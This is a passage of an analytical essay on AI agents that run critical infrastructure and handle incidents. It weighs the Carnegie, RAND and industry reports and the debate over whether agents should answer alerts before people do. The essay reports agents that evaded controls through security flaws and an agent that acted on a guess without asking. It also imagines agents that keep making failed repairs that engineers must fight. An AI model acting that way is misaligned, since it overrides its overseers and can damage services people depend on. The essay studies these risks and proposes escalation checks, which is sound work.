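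The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such systems will need risk management, testing, logs and human oversight, but these duties do not apply yet. The category depends on the AI system's purpose, so it can include systems that advise as well as those that act. An agent that restarts a web shop's checkout service would normally fall outside the category, even if many other services depend on the checkout.

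### The Carnegie paper

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe. They published the paper on 3 December 2026 through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They write that electricity grids, transport and communications are coming to rely on AI for their core work, and that as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be there to step in or reverse a decision.

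They also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI system in a remote data centre to decide how to restore power after a blackout. If the data centre is in the blackout area and its generators run out of fuel, the operator loses the system it needs to restore power. A dependency graph of the grid alone would omit this circular dependency.

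Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern with more at stake. Their recommendations to US federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations adapt practices that reduced the risks of earlier technologies. They want the recommendations in place soon, before it becomes too expensive to change course.

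They base this on a year of research and long experience with other technologies. They also cite large cloud outages, which they see as confirming their January 2024 warning about relying on a handful of cloud companies. The outages do support that warning, because the DynamoDB failure disrupted a great many services at once. But the outages are much weaker evidence of how often an AI system in a control room would make a harmful decision. The comparison with the internet is a reason to build in safeguards early, but an operator cannot use it to determine which safeguards work.

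### How much agreement among experts is worth

Other groups have reached similar conclusions by asking people who do the work. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It is mainly about attackers who use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats such attacks as one of two sources of risk and failures of the AI that operators install as the other. An infrastructure agent's misjudgement of a command falls into the second category, so most of the 18 recommendations apply to it only indirectly.

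Seventy specialists can reliably report what their industry does and what worries them, and they may know about failures that no company has published. But they read the same guidance and go to the same conferences, so their agreement is not equivalent to 70 independent tests. Some experts also have a commercial interest in their advice. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that operators should be able to see what is happening in their industrial systems before they add AI. This is plausible, but Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells industrial cybersecurity.

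Nobody can work out how often AI systems fail in essential services without knowing where they are in use, and that information may be missing too. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from the British trade body techUK, urges the government to map where AI is used across these services and who is responsible for it. It also recommends criteria for when a decision made with AI needs extra safeguards, and incident reports that cover AI.

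Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research institute RAND, argues that countries and companies that prepare for recurring AI accidents could end up ahead of those that merely developed AI first. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will have accidents as a normal part of their operation. His four scenarios show that preparation could give them this advantage under certain assumptions. An operator can test a small part of the argument directly, for instance by timing how long staff take to switch a plant to manual control.

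### Should an agent or a person respond first?

Engineers who run online services disagree about who should answer an alert. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first. He says companies set their alerts to go off rarely because each one may wake an engineer. An agent does not need sleep, so it could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a 3% rise in slow responses. It would fix what it can, prepare other fixes for an engineer to approve, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected.

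Tane would also have agents examine every change before release. An agent might check live traffic to find out whether a database migration will lock a table that customers are using. The agent forecasts the effect by investigating, so it doesn't need a model trained on past changes. This approach depends on what he calls an operations graph, which connects measurements, releases, code and the teams responsible. If "reports" is missing from that graph, the agent has no obvious reason to check it.

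He is building a product based on this idea and gives no measurements, but he suggests a trial. A team picks its noisiest alert and gives an agent read access to the logs and measurements. For two weeks, the agent posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers find something the agent missed.

The trial needs few resources and can do little harm, but it is too easy. People dismiss the noisiest alert without reading it, presumably because it is nearly always false. If it goes off 300 times and three of those are real faults, an agent that calls every alert false will be right 99% of the time. The trial also tests only diagnosis, not the repairs that cause damage.

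Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about the incidents that an agent cannot handle. Tane assumes the agent will then call a person. Hochstein thinks it may instead keep trying and make things worse. Engineers would then arrive late to a problem that was already too hard and now includes the agent's changes. They might even have to fight the agent while it continues its repairs.

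He starts from Ashby's law, the control-theory principle that a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. That complexity lets an agent deal with many kinds of fault but makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. He points to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. He also cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get around controls and pursue their goals, which he would call unreasonable in a colleague. He thinks better models will not solve this, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human.

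Hochstein has no measurements either, and aircraft software is a loose comparison. Part of his scenario has some support from the small test in which failed repairs by STRATUS seemed to make later ones harder. How often agents would persist in this way on live systems is unknown and depends on whether they detect that a problem is beyond their abilities.

### Can an agent recognise a case it cannot handle?

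*AIR* (2026), a design for detecting and repairing harm done by agents, suggests that agents report their confidence in each decision and repair, and that low-confidence cases go to a person or a second check. This is a proposal, so it leaves open how well reported confidence would separate hard cases from easy ones.

Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year and its agent cannot handle 20 of them. The company can choose how confident the agent must be to act alone. The detection rates behind this table are invented:

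| Confidence required | Hard cases sent to a person | Easy cases sent to a person | Hard cases the agent tries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 294 | 1 |
| Medium | 16 | 98 | 4 |
| Low | 10 | 20 | 10 |

With the medium setting, engineers get 114 calls, of which only 14% are necessary. That would still be much less work than 1,000 calls, so Tane's plan could look like a success for months. Hochstein's incident would be among the four hard cases that the agent tries alone. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much harm those four cases do. A web shop might lose an hour of orders, while a waterworks could end up with a contaminated supply.

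The table also assumes that the agent is usually less confident about hard cases. That assumption can fail when a dependency is hidden, since an agent could be highly confident about the column rename and still break "reports". Learned models can also produce outputs when they should stop, as GridSFM did at loads with no permitted solution. Noticing doubt is not enough if the agent acts anyway. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed, but it had not asked anyone first.

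An operator can leave part of the decision to an ordinary program instead. The program could ask a person to review any type of action that has no track record, much as Meta's RADAR excludes new runbooks. It could also ask for review when nobody has recently verified what depends on the target, which would catch some cases of state novelty. Finally, it could stop the agent after one failed repair, which would limit the damage in Hochstein's scenario even if nobody had recognised the case as new. A familiar action with bad timing, like the deletion that took down DynamoDB, could pass all three rules.

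To measure how well an agent recognizes unfamiliar faults, operators could inject familiar and unfamiliar faults into a copy of the system and count how often the agent calls a person before it changes anything. A repair rate does not measure this, because it counts a failed repair the same way whether the agent asked for help at once or spent an hour making the fault worse.

The person who takes the call also has to be able to solve the problem. With the medium setting, an engineer who used to deal with 100 incidents a year would see about 11, and a larger share of them would be hard. With so little practice, the engineer could lose skills, as CISA and its partners warn, and regular drills without the agent would help prevent this. The agent also has to call early enough. In the tank example with the limited inflow, the technician had eight minutes to spare, so an agent that spent ten minutes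 on its own repairs before calling would let the tank overflow.
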